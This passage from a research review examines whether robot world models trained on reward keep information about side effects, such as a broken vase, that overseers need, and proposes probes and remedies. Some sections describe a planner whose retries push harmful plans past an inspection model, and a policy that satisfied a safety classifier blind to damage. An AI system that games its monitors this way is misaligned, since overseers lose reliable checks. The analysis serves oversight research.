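| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network hardly improved the real score but was much better at memorising. Dropout, a common way to restrain a network by switching off random units during training, didn't reliably help.

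In the corridor, a run is the nearest equivalent of a word. All its images share the same wallpaper and lighting, and the vase usually stays intact or broken for many steps. If training and test images come from the same runs, a probe can identify the run and memorise whether its vase was broken. We should therefore test the probe on runs left out of its training, and give each run a random label to check for memorisation.

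Testing whether a probe has learned only position requires a different control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a suitable one for language models. Its probes predict which of a model's hidden states will succeed when researchers patch them back into the model. States early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success partly from position. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same point in the chain. All 50 main probes outperformed it, so they had learned more than position.

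For the vase, we would shuffle the "intact" and "broken" labels among images with the robot in the same cell. In our ordinary runs, the probe would still score 96% with the shuffled labels, which would show that the latent encodes only the robot's position.

These controls are compatible with the advice to use the best possible probe, because the two guard against different mistakes. Someone who claims that the latent contains the vase needs the controls, since memorisation can make a missing vase look present. Someone who claims that the vase is missing needs the strongest probe available and enough data to train it, since a weak probe can fail to detect a vase that the latent does contain.

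An untrained encoder is the other essential baseline. In the *MotionJEPA* experiments, the untrained encoder's latents held usable information about Pong's ball that training removed. If a probe for the vase works on the untrained encoder but fails on the trained one, training has made the vase harder to read. If it fails on both, the images may be too small or the probe too weak.

### From encoded to imagined latents

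All these tests can succeed on latents encoded from real images even when the model's predictions are wrong. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) shows this on CartPole with a perfect encoder. Adding noise to the dynamics lowered the planner's reward, but probes of the encoded state kept an R² of 1. A second version mixed the state variables with an invertible nonlinear function. The linear probe then did poorly even without noise, while the nonlinear probe kept an R² of 1.

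They also trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks, both from images and from state variables. They fitted two-layer probes and compared each probe's error with that of a probe trained on shuffled targets. Errors for positions were mostly between 0% and 7% of the shuffled error, and errors for velocities were between 3% and 22%. The probes predicted velocity much less accurately from models trained on images than from models trained on state variables.

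To test the dynamics, they ran each model forward under recorded actions and measured how well the imagined latents matched the encodings of the real observations. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards even when the match was very poor. On CartPole, the imagined futures of all three image-trained models diverged from the true trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. This is direct evidence about an image-trained TD-MPC2, but they probed only variables of the simulated machine, not those of a separate object such as the vase.

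Even a good match wouldn't guarantee that the latent keeps information about the vase, because Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's score weights each latent coordinate by its variance. If the vase's coordinates account for 1% of the variance and the dynamics replace them with their average values, an otherwise perfect score falls only from 1 to 0.99.

An imagined latent may also hold the information in a different form from an encoded one, as the MuZero plots suggested. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) trained a small network on encoded images from TwoRoom, an environment where an agent moves between two rooms, to estimate how many steps separate two latents. When Singh applied the network to imagined latents from two versions of LeWorldModel, its error rose by 3% for the version with accurate dynamics and by 74% for the other. Training the network on both encoded and imagined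 latents cut the 74% increase to 11%, so the imagined latents still held much of the information.

We should test a vase probe the same way, by applying the original probe to imagined latents and then fitting a new one to them, with labels from a simulator that carries out the same actions. If only the new probe works, the dynamics have kept the information in another form. If both fail, the information is probably gone or too faint to use.

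### Readable information that the planner doesn't use

Three comparisons show that probe scores can be a poor guide to planning success. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of LeWorldModel on the block-pushing task Push-T, changing only the additional losses. The versions' probe scores for state and actions differed by at most 0.03 in R², but their planning success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%.

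A linear probe can find the direction in the latent that records the block's position, but LeWorldModel's planner minimises the distance to the goal's latent, and that distance depends on every direction. To test whether it tracks real distance from the goal, Wang and colleagues drew 64 random plans for each of 30 pairs of start and goal, and ranked the plans by both distances. The rank correlation was 0.28 for plain LeWorldModel and about 0.41 for a version also trained to recover actions from pairs of latents.

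The 43-point gap appeared after a single pass through the training data, with one training run per version. After longer training, the best version scored 98.7%, compared with a published 96% for LeWorldModel. The result still shows that versions with similar probe scores can differ greatly in planning, but those differences may shrink with training.

Singh's case is more extreme. A linear probe recovered the agent's position in TwoRoom with an R² of 0.99, but the planner's latent distance correlated with true distance at only 0.43. Beyond about 120 units, latent distance fell as true distance grew, so a plan could score better by moving away from the goal. With goals 100 steps away, the planner succeeded in 26% of trials. Without retraining the model, Singh replaced the latent distance with the distance between positions read out by the probe, and success rose to 88%. Using the network that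 estimated the number of steps raised it to 98%.

This result comes from one simple environment with one training run per model, but the intervention makes the explanation convincing. The latents held the position throughout, and the planner's cost used it poorly. Maes and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in TwoRoom, where LeWorldModel matched or beat PLDM, another decoder-free model, on every probe but planned worse.

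By contrast, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, compared ways of pretraining an encoder on nine Atari games and found that encoders from which a linear probe could better predict rewards also led to better play. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues trained a new agent on each encoder, and that agent could learn which directions of the latent mattered. LeWorldModel's planner can't learn this because it uses a fixed distance. The probes in the 2022 study predicted reward and an expert's actions, so they don't test whether the latent contains objects that don't affect the reward.

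### Distractors drawn in the wrong place

Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) tested for such objects directly in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*. Their model, LeWAM, is a JEPA that also learns to produce actions. They trained it on human demonstrations of Push-T and five robot-arm tasks, and added moving objects that had no effect on the task. In Push-T, these were a dot that followed a looping curve and a bar that slid along the top edge. In the robot-arm tasks, they were two wobbling grey boxes, larger than the objects the robot handled.

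One study compared LeWAM with LeWorldModel, Dreamer and RecWAM. RecWAM predicts a compressed form of the image, from which a decoder can rebuild the image. The study fitted linear probes for the task's objects and for the distractors, and counted negative R² values as zero.

| Model | Task objects, average R² | Distractors, average R² | Distractors, range over six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWAM | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
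| LeWorldModel | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dreamer | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.00–0.81 |
| RecWAM | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.61–0.86 |

Probes trained on shuffled targets scored zero or below, as expected. The two decoder-free models appear to have deleted the distractors. Dreamer's scores are more surprising because it was trained to reconstruct the whole image, yet the distractors were easy to read from its latent in one task and almost unreadable in most of the others. The boxes were large, so the usual explanation that small objects add little to a pixel loss doesn't fit well.

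Hegde and colleagues then froze LeWAM and trained a decoder on its latents. In imagined frames of Push-T, the distractors were almost completely missing. In Lift, where the robot has to pick up a cube, the boxes were either missing or in the wrong place. They attribute the misplaced boxes to the decoder, which is plausible because every training image contained two boxes, so the decoder could have learned to draw them.

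A misplaced box in a decoded picture is worse for an inspector than a missing one, because nothing in the picture marks it as a guess. A probe that outputs probabilities can at least show uncertainty, for example by giving a 50% probability that an object is broken. With a decoded picture, we would need a further test: move only the real object and check whether the drawn object moves with it.

The evidence that LeWAM drops distractors is good but incomplete. The published probes are linear, so they can't rule out that the latent encodes distractors nonlinearly. Some weak linear information may also remain. On one task, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.20 with the distractors' true positions, which would give an R² of about 0.04 after rescaling. The LeWorldModel result is also hard to reconcile with the test by Byrd and colleagues, in which sliding rectangles at the edge of the picture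 ruined the same kind of model. Nonlinear probes might show whether LeWorldModel drops one kind of distractor and keeps the other.

*Mind the Gap* (2026), which studies planning with LeWorldModel at two time scales, also trained a decoder on frozen latents, with more reassuring results. It found only a moderate loss of fidelity in images decoded from predicted latents, with the main geometry and the agent's position preserved. However, an image can have the right geometry and still show an individual object, such as a vase, incorrectly.

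### An experiment for three objectives

Nobody appears to have run the test that would settle the question for TD-MPC, DBC and a reconstructing model such as DreamerV3. The test needs a slightly different corridor, with two lanes that lead past the vase and rejoin beyond it. The robot breaks the vase if it takes the left lane and misses it if it takes the right. Both lanes take the same number of steps and earn the same reward, so the robot's final position doesn't reveal whether the vase is broken.

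The vase starts intact in half of the runs, and a coin toss decides the lane. All three methods train on the same recorded images and actions, with the same image encoder and latent sizes as close as possible. Each method trains several times from different starting weights, since training only once can give a misleading result. Half of the models train with the ordinary reward, and the other half with a reward that is 0.5 lower at every step after the vase breaks, which makes the vase relevant to the reward.

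We would first probe the latents of real images, balancing the vase's condition at every position and testing on runs not used for training. We would use everything from linear probes to large nonlinear networks, with shuffled labels and an untrained encoder as controls. For DreamerV3, the probe should read both parts of the latent.

We would then run each model forward from an image taken before the lanes divide, and probe the imagined latent for a time several steps after they rejoin. DBC doesn't plan, but its dynamics model can still produce these latents. Two comparisons matter:

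- among runs in the right lane, can the probe tell an intact vase from one that was already broken?
- among runs with an initially intact vase, can it tell the left lane, where the vase breaks, from the right?

Dynamics that copy the vase's condition forward would pass the first comparison and fail the second. However, a model could pass the second if its latent encoded the robot's lane instead of the vase's condition. Runs that begin with a broken vase can test for this. The vase ends up broken in both lanes, so a probe that can still tell the lanes apart must be using information about the robot's route.

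Guessing gives 50% in every comparison. With 10,000 independent test runs, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so even a small effect would show. The experimenters should decide what counts as missing before they look at the results. A reasonable rule is to count the object as missing if the best probe scores below 55% on a model trained with the ordinary reward, while the same kind of probe scores above 95% on the model trained with the penalty. If the probe failed on both models, we would suspect the probe, the images or the training.

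The earlier theory and experiments suggest these results for models trained with the ordinary reward:

| Model | Latents of real images | Imagined latents after a break |
|---|---|---|
| DBC | close to 50% if its metric loss works as intended | close to 50% |
| TD-MPC | probably well above 50% | uncertain, because missing one break adds little to the loss |
| DreamerV3 | high if the vase is large and distinct | high on average, with some missed breaks |

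The TD-MPC row is the least certain, since Pendharkar's reward-trained JEPA lost a patch that the agent could switch. A score near 50% for TD-MPC would mean that ordinary training can remove side effects from the latent even without a loss designed to do so. If DBC scored well above 50%, its metric loss would remove less information in practice than the theory implies. The experimenters should also repeat the test with a smaller vase, since DreamerV3's result may depend mainly on how many pixels the vase covers.

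## Which consequences that matter to people can go unseen, and how can they be kept visible?

A consequence can have no link to reward, a weak link, or a link through the robot's later movements. In the original corridor, breaking the vase doesn't affect reward. The link is weak if a broken vase lowers the reward by 0.01 per step, and it runs through the dynamics if the shards stop the robot from reaching cell 2. The table shows what an overseer should expect to find when probing the imagined latents in each case, based on the objectives rather than measurements.

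| Training objective | Vase doesn't affect reward | Broken vase costs 0.01 per step | Shards block the way ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | easy to miss | easy to miss | visible |
| TD-MPC | the break is easy to miss | the break is easy to miss | visible |
| Deep bisimulation | missing by design | faint | visible |
| JEPA without reward | depends on how predictable the vase is | same as without the penalty | more likely to be visible, because the vase helps to predict the robot's position |
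| Reconstruction | visible if large and distinct | same as without the penalty | visible if large and distinct |

Making the reward depend weakly on the vase may give designers false confidence that the model will encode it. Suppose they add the 0.01 penalty and the vase is broken in half of the training data. With γ = 0.9, the penalty changes the value of a state by 0.1, so a value head that ignores the vase and guesses the midpoint is wrong by 0.05. The squared error is only 0.0025, and the reward head adds even less. Fully minimizing the objective now requires encoding the vase, but the training signal for doing so is weak.

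The last column applies only until the robot has passed the shards. Even before that, a latent trained on reward needs to record only that the way is blocked. A fallen chair and a fallen person lead to the same rewards if they block the corridor for the same length of time. An overseer could therefore learn that the robot is about to stop without learning that it will stop against a person.

### The box in the corner

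*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test for side effects, in which an agent has to reach a goal in a grid with a box in its way. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. A separate performance score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent can't push it back. The agent has to take a longer route to keep the box movable, because the shorter one leaves it stuck. A detour of up to nine steps gives a better hidden score than leaving the box in a corner.

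Leike and colleagues tested two standard agents, neither of which learns a world model, in this and other environments. Both learned to earn the visible reward but did badly on the hidden scores wherever these differed from the reward. Leike and colleagues expected this because neither agent has a mechanism for handling goals missing from the reward.

The box affects reward through the dynamics, because a box that can't move acts as a wall and the agent has to keep track of it on the way to the goal. Once the agent has passed the box, the box's position no longer affects the reward, but this is when an overseer would want to know whether the box is stuck.

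One proposed solution is to penalise an agent for the difference between the state it brings about and the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. Leike and colleagues warn that this penalty is probably sensitive to the choice of variables and distance measure. A learned latent can be a particularly bad choice, because if a bisimulation encoder gives the intact and broken vase the same latent, the distance between them is zero and the agent is not penalised for breaking the vase.

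Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar attribute negative side effects to an agent's incomplete knowledge. A decoder-free model can develop such a gap in knowledge during training, even if its training images clearly show an object such as a vase.

### When the camera can't show the danger

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied another way a world model can lack safety-relevant information. They distinguish two failures. In an estimation gap, the current observation doesn't reveal whether the situation is dangerous. In a prediction gap, observations reveal the damage once it has happened, but the model can't predict it from earlier ones.

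To test for an estimation gap, they had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay below 72°C. They trained one Dreamer model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, using 180 recordings of a person steering the arm to lift the pan. For each model they then trained a safety filter with the rule

Q(z, a) = min( ℓ(z), max Q(z′, a′) ),

where ℓ(z) is positive if the latent looks safe and negative if it looks unsafe, and the maximum is over the next action. Q is therefore the worst safety score along the best available future. When it falls too low for the robot's default action, the filter takes over.

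The default action was to leave the pan on the hotplate. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the filter with colour images alone failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

To test for a prediction gap, researchers had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. The camera could show spilled rice, but not whether the bottle was full. One model received only camera data, and a second also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch made this mistake only once.

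Kim and colleagues propose a diagnostic for each gap. For the first, they train a linear probe to predict the safety label from the encoded observation, then measure the fraction of uncertainty about the label that the probe removes. This fraction is the usable information for linear probes divided by its maximum. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe cases.

| Task and sensors | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
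|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 87.0% | 62.6% |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 83.8% | 68.7% |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 99.5% | 98.8% |

The probe for wax removed only 22% of the uncertainty, even though its accuracy was 87%. For rice, the camera's near-perfect score shows only that a probe can recognise a spill that has already happened.

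The second diagnostic tests prediction by giving the model three observed steps, running it forward for 16 more and checking whether a classifier labels the predicted states correctly. For wax, the F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.899 with colour images and 0.986 with infrared added. A score over all cases can hide the few that matter most. For rice, the camera-only model scored 0.988 and the model with touch 0.991, but in the cases where they disagreed, the camera-only model was right about 25% of the time and the model with touch about 75%.

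In one wax example, the colour-only model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would end in overheating. Such errors may explain why its filter so rarely lifted the pan. In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle heated up inside a hot disc but looked burnt only after leaving it. The safety policy trained on colour images stayed in the disc, where the damage never became visible, while the policy with infrared drove out in time.

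Hidden state caused these failures, not the reward. The colour-only wax model already had a decoder, and Kim and colleagues trained its safety classifier jointly with the rest of the model. A decoder and joint training can both preserve information that an encoder would otherwise discard, but neither could supply a temperature that the images barely showed.

Their first diagnostic can't by itself tell these causes apart, because a probe fails both when the image doesn't show the danger and when the encoder drops it. For the vase, a strong classifier trained on the raw images would settle which cause applies. A prediction gap can also arise without hidden state. For example, TD-MPC might encode a broken vase in the latent of a real image and still fail to predict the break.

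Kim and colleagues then looked for ways to make a robot with only a colour camera safer. For the wax, they trained a model that receives colour images but has to reconstruct infrared images as well. Its probe score stayed low, at 0.15, because it still received only colour images, but its F1 score rose to 0.943 and its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model seems to have learned that lifting the pan reduces the risk, even though it couldn't estimate the wax's temperature. On average, its filter intervened earlier than the one with infrared input, and at much more variable temperatures.

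For the rice, they adjusted the spill probability at which the controller stops the robot. They used 50 recorded spills to choose thresholds that should let through about 12% of the movements that cause a spill. The thresholds were 2% for the camera-only model and 24% for the model with touch. In new trials with a full bottle, both controllers let the robot pour 14% of the time. With an empty bottle, which was safe to tilt, the controller with touch allowed the movement in 60% of trials and the camera-only controller in 18%. Mootz and colleagues predicted that controllers would block safe movements in this way when their latents merge safe and unsafe states.

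### Hazards lost in compression

The review *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats compression as a separate problem from partial observability. The encoder may drop a hazard that is present in the data, even if the latent keeps enough information to predict average reward or reconstruct the image. The review distinguishes a latent that is sufficient for the task from one that is sufficient for safety. Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward and still differ in something needed to choose a safe action.

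The review has little direct evidence for this mechanism. It relies mainly on RePo, which drops reconstruction, and on another study of visual distractions. Both studies measured agents' task performance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such results don't establish which features of a latent representation encode a physical hazard. They also warn against assuming that a feature is irrelevant to safety because it is irrelevant to reward.

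One proposal is to judge a model's errors by whether they change a safety-relevant decision, such as which plans are allowed or which plan is safest. This avoids treating every wrong pixel as equally serious, but someone has to write down the constraints first. Suppose one model predicts that a plan will break a vase and another predicts that it won't. If the constraints forbid breaking the vase, the two models allow different plans and the test detects the error. Without that constraint, both models allow the same plans and the test misses it.

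### How much harm can the planner do?

If the predicted returns don't depend on the vase, the planner can't choose a plan for the sake of breaking the vase or hiding the damage. This rules out one kind of deliberate harm, but the planner can still choose a harmful plan for other reasons. Suppose the corridor has a left lane with the vase and a right lane that takes one step longer. The return is 8.1 for the left lane and 7.29 for the right, so the planner always takes the left lane and breaks the vase.

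People can also check for damage in real camera images, without using the world model. The rice results support this, since a linear probe recognised spills almost perfectly once they had happened. Such a check can stop a robot before it breaks a second vase and provide labels for training a better predictor, but it can't save the first vase. It can also come too late when damage continues after the robot reacts, as with wax that keeps melting after the arm lifts the pan.

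An overseer may also be able to infer the damage from other predictions. The latent has to record the robot's position because the reward depends on it. If the overseer reads the predicted route and sees a vase on it in the current image, they can conclude that the robot will hit the vase. This may be enough for direct collisions, but it works less well for indirect effects, such as dishes that fall because the robot pulls a mug out too quickly.

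### When must someone name the consequence?

The remedies differ in whether designers have to think of the vase before they train the model.

| Remedy | Must designers name the consequence before training? |
|---|---|
| Cost signal or jointly trained head | yes |
| More rewards | not explicitly, but some reward must depend on it |
| Decoder | no, if the camera shows it clearly |
| Frozen pretrained features | no, if the features record it |
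| Action-bisimulation | no, but it can still drop the vase |
| Separate inspection model | no, if that model preserves general visual detail |

A probe needs labels, so an overseer who uses one eventually has to specify which consequence to look for. Someone who first worries about the vase after deployment only has to train a new probe if the latent still encodes the vase, but otherwise has to retrain the world model.

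### Cost signals and extra rewards

The most direct remedy is to add a head that predicts whether the vase is broken and to let its gradient reach the encoder. If the vase is broken in half of the training data, a head that gets no information about the vase has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the two losses are weighted equally, that is more than 270 times the error of 0.0025 from the small reward penalty. Adding the head doesn't have to change the planner's goal, because the planner doesn't have to use the head's output.

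The designers should train the head to predict the vase's condition at every step, so that the latent has to keep recording it. A cost signal that marks only the moment the vase breaks doesn't train the model to remember the break afterwards. The designers should also train the head on imagined latents, because an overseer will read those. Kim and colleagues did this for the rice by training the classifier on sequences in which the model observed three steps and predicted the next 13.

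There is good evidence that direct supervision works. In Pendharkar's tests, reward labels on 5% of the steps were enough to restore a cue that a JEPA had lost, and Zhu and colleagues greatly improved planning by training a latent to record object positions. But both groups chose the important features in advance. A head trained to predict damage also needs examples of it, which may be rare or expensive to collect, and extra training losses can displace other features, as Levy and colleagues found with their photographs.

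Using the head's output to choose plans adds a further risk, because the planner's search will favour plans that the head wrongly labels as safe. The vehicle that stayed in the hot disc is an extreme example, since its policy learned to satisfy a safety classifier that couldn't detect the damage.

The same idea extends to training on many tasks, where each reward adds the variables it depends on to those the model has to represent. Similarly, value equivalence constrains a model more when it has to hold for more functions. Designers don't have to single out the vase if one of the tasks involves it, such as moving ornaments without breaking them.

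Training on many tasks can still miss the ones that depend on a particular object. Suppose each household task has a 2% chance of depending on the vase. With 80 tasks, as many as the largest multitask TD-MPC2 models trained on, there is a 20% chance that none depends on it. Each task also needs its own reward and training data, and multitask TD-MPC2 may still discard information about the vase during tasks that don't depend on it.

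### Decoders and pretrained features

Decoders cope badly with moving backgrounds and small objects, but the wax experiment suggests a useful extension, which is to have the decoder reconstruct readings from a sensor available only during training. The model learned the effect of lifting the pan from the infrared target, although the robot had no infrared camera when it used the model. Someone still has to choose the sensor, but a thermal camera covers many possible burns and fires without a label for each one.

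Frozen pretrained features are another general target. In *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026) build TC-WM on DINOv2, an image encoder that others had trained on general images. World-model training doesn't change DINOv2, so no reward or prediction loss can remove the vase from its output. TC-WM, which uses no reward, compresses these features linearly into a smaller latent and trains a linear decoder to reconstruct them from that latent. It also learns to predict the next latent and the robot's next joint and gripper readings. A contrastive loss ties part of the latent to the current readings.

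Compression could still discard information about the vase. Fu and colleagues define a good latent as one that preserves the robot's present joint and gripper readings and is sufficient to predict future ones. A latent can meet this definition without representing a vase that has no effect on those readings. Only the reconstruction loss trains the model to keep that information.

The feature reconstruction loss also turned out to be the most important one for planning. Fu and colleagues removed each loss in turn on a task in which a robot arm lifts an object. Without feature reconstruction, planning success and the quality of decoded images both fell sharply. The error in predicting the next latent was low only because the latents had collapsed and were trivial to predict. Without the losses tied to the robot's readings, planning success fell but image quality stayed mostly the same. Designers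 therefore have a practical reason to keep the reconstruction loss even if they don't care about objects irrelevant to the reward, such as vases.

An overseer should probe the whole TC-WM latent, because information about an object such as a vase could be in either of its two parts. The part meant for the robot's readings predicted them with an R² of 0.592, while the other part, which has three times as many coordinates, reached 0.680. This suggests that the model doesn't separate robot from scene very strictly.

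Fu and colleagues didn't test an object that the task ignores. The rice experiment is more informative here because its camera encoder was DINOv3, a later version of the same frozen encoder. A linear probe on DINOv3's features detected spills with 98.8% balanced accuracy, and Kim and colleagues counted anything over five visible grains as a spill. Many of the spills may have been much larger, but the result is still encouraging evidence that general features can preserve a small mess without being trained to do so.

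TC-WM has drawbacks too. It needs the robot's joint and gripper readings during training, and its compression can lose fine visual detail. Other models predicted images better on several visually complex tasks. Frozen features can also carry textures, lighting and backgrounds into the latent, using up its capacity.

### Keeping what the agent controls

Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, base their method, action-bisimulation, on control instead of reward. They first train an encoder ψ by inverse dynamics, with a penalty that discourages it from recording anything that doesn't help to identify the action. They then define the distance between two states as

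d(s, t) = (1 − c) ‖ψ(s) − ψ(t)‖₁ + c E[ W₁(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ],

where the average is over random actions. This is close to the bisimulation metric of Ferns and colleagues, with the difference in ψ in place of the difference in reward. A second encoder learns latents whose distances match d.

The second term extends the method beyond the next step. A wall changes the result of an action only when the agent is next to it, so ψ responds only to adjacent walls. The metric passes this difference back to earlier states. When Rudolph and colleagues added obstacles to a grid world, the latents from ψ changed only for adjacent obstacles, while those from action-bisimulation also changed for more distant ones. In a corridor world, the action-bisimulation latents did not respond to obstacles outside the corridor, which were visible but out of reach.

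Agents learned faster when they started from these latents than from other pretrained encoders, especially in a maze with video in the background. Agents that used plain inverse dynamics reached similar final scores in three environments, so the main benefit there was speed.

In our corridor, such a method doesn't keep the vase, even though the agent can affect it, because inverse dynamics lets ψ leave the vase out. Two states that differ only in the vase then have the same ψ, and each action takes both to the same position. Both terms of the distance are therefore zero, and the encoder merges the intact and broken states, just as ordinary bisimulation does.

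If shards blocked the robot's way, this would change, because the vase's condition would then determine whether moving forward has any effect. But the difference would disappear again once the robot had passed. Action-bisimulation is therefore better at preserving information about what obstructs the robot than about the damage it causes.

Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with an example. If a small display in the corner of the screen shows the agent's last action, ψ is likely to encode the display but not the agent. They also prove that, under their assumptions, the latents hold no information about features that neither respond to the agent nor affect what it controls. Goals and people walking past can fall into this group. An inspector would benefit more from a rule that keeps every variable the robot can influence, like the one in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent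 State Abstraction* or the first variant of Denoised MDPs.

### A second model for inspection

A decoder-free model can choose the plan, and a separate, more detailed model can then predict the plan's consequences for a probe or a person to examine. TD-MPC's planner usually tests about 3,000 action sequences before each action, but the detailed model only has to run the chosen one. It could be a thousand times slower per sequence and still take less computing time than the search, if both models run the same number of steps.

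The rice controller already has this structure. One network proposes a movement, and a separately trained world model predicts whether it will cause a spill. When the predicted risk is too high, the robot stays still. With the touch sensor, this arrangement stopped most spills and still let the robot tilt most of the empty bottles. The camera-only results show that a second model doesn't help much if it lacks the necessary sensor.

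Replanning after every action makes inspection harder, because the plan an overseer approved may not be the one the robot follows. The second model has to check every new plan, so it must be fast enough to keep up. A person could realistically look only at the plans that an automatic probe flags.

Letting the planner retry after a rejection can also raise the chance that a harmful plan gets through. Suppose the inspection model misses 12% of harmful plans, and the planner keeps proposing new plans until one passes. If the first ten plans are all harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that one of them passes is 1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72%. Stopping after the first rejection, as the rice controller does, keeps the chance at 12%.

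Wang and colleagues point out that a model used for evaluation is good evidence only if it is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates and simulates conditions that cover the real ones. Two models trained on the same recordings can easily miss the same things. If the robot never broke anything in those recordings, even a model that reconstructs every pixel could not have learned from them what happens when a wheel hits a vase. Designers would have to add examples from a simulator or record the robot breaking some cheap vases.
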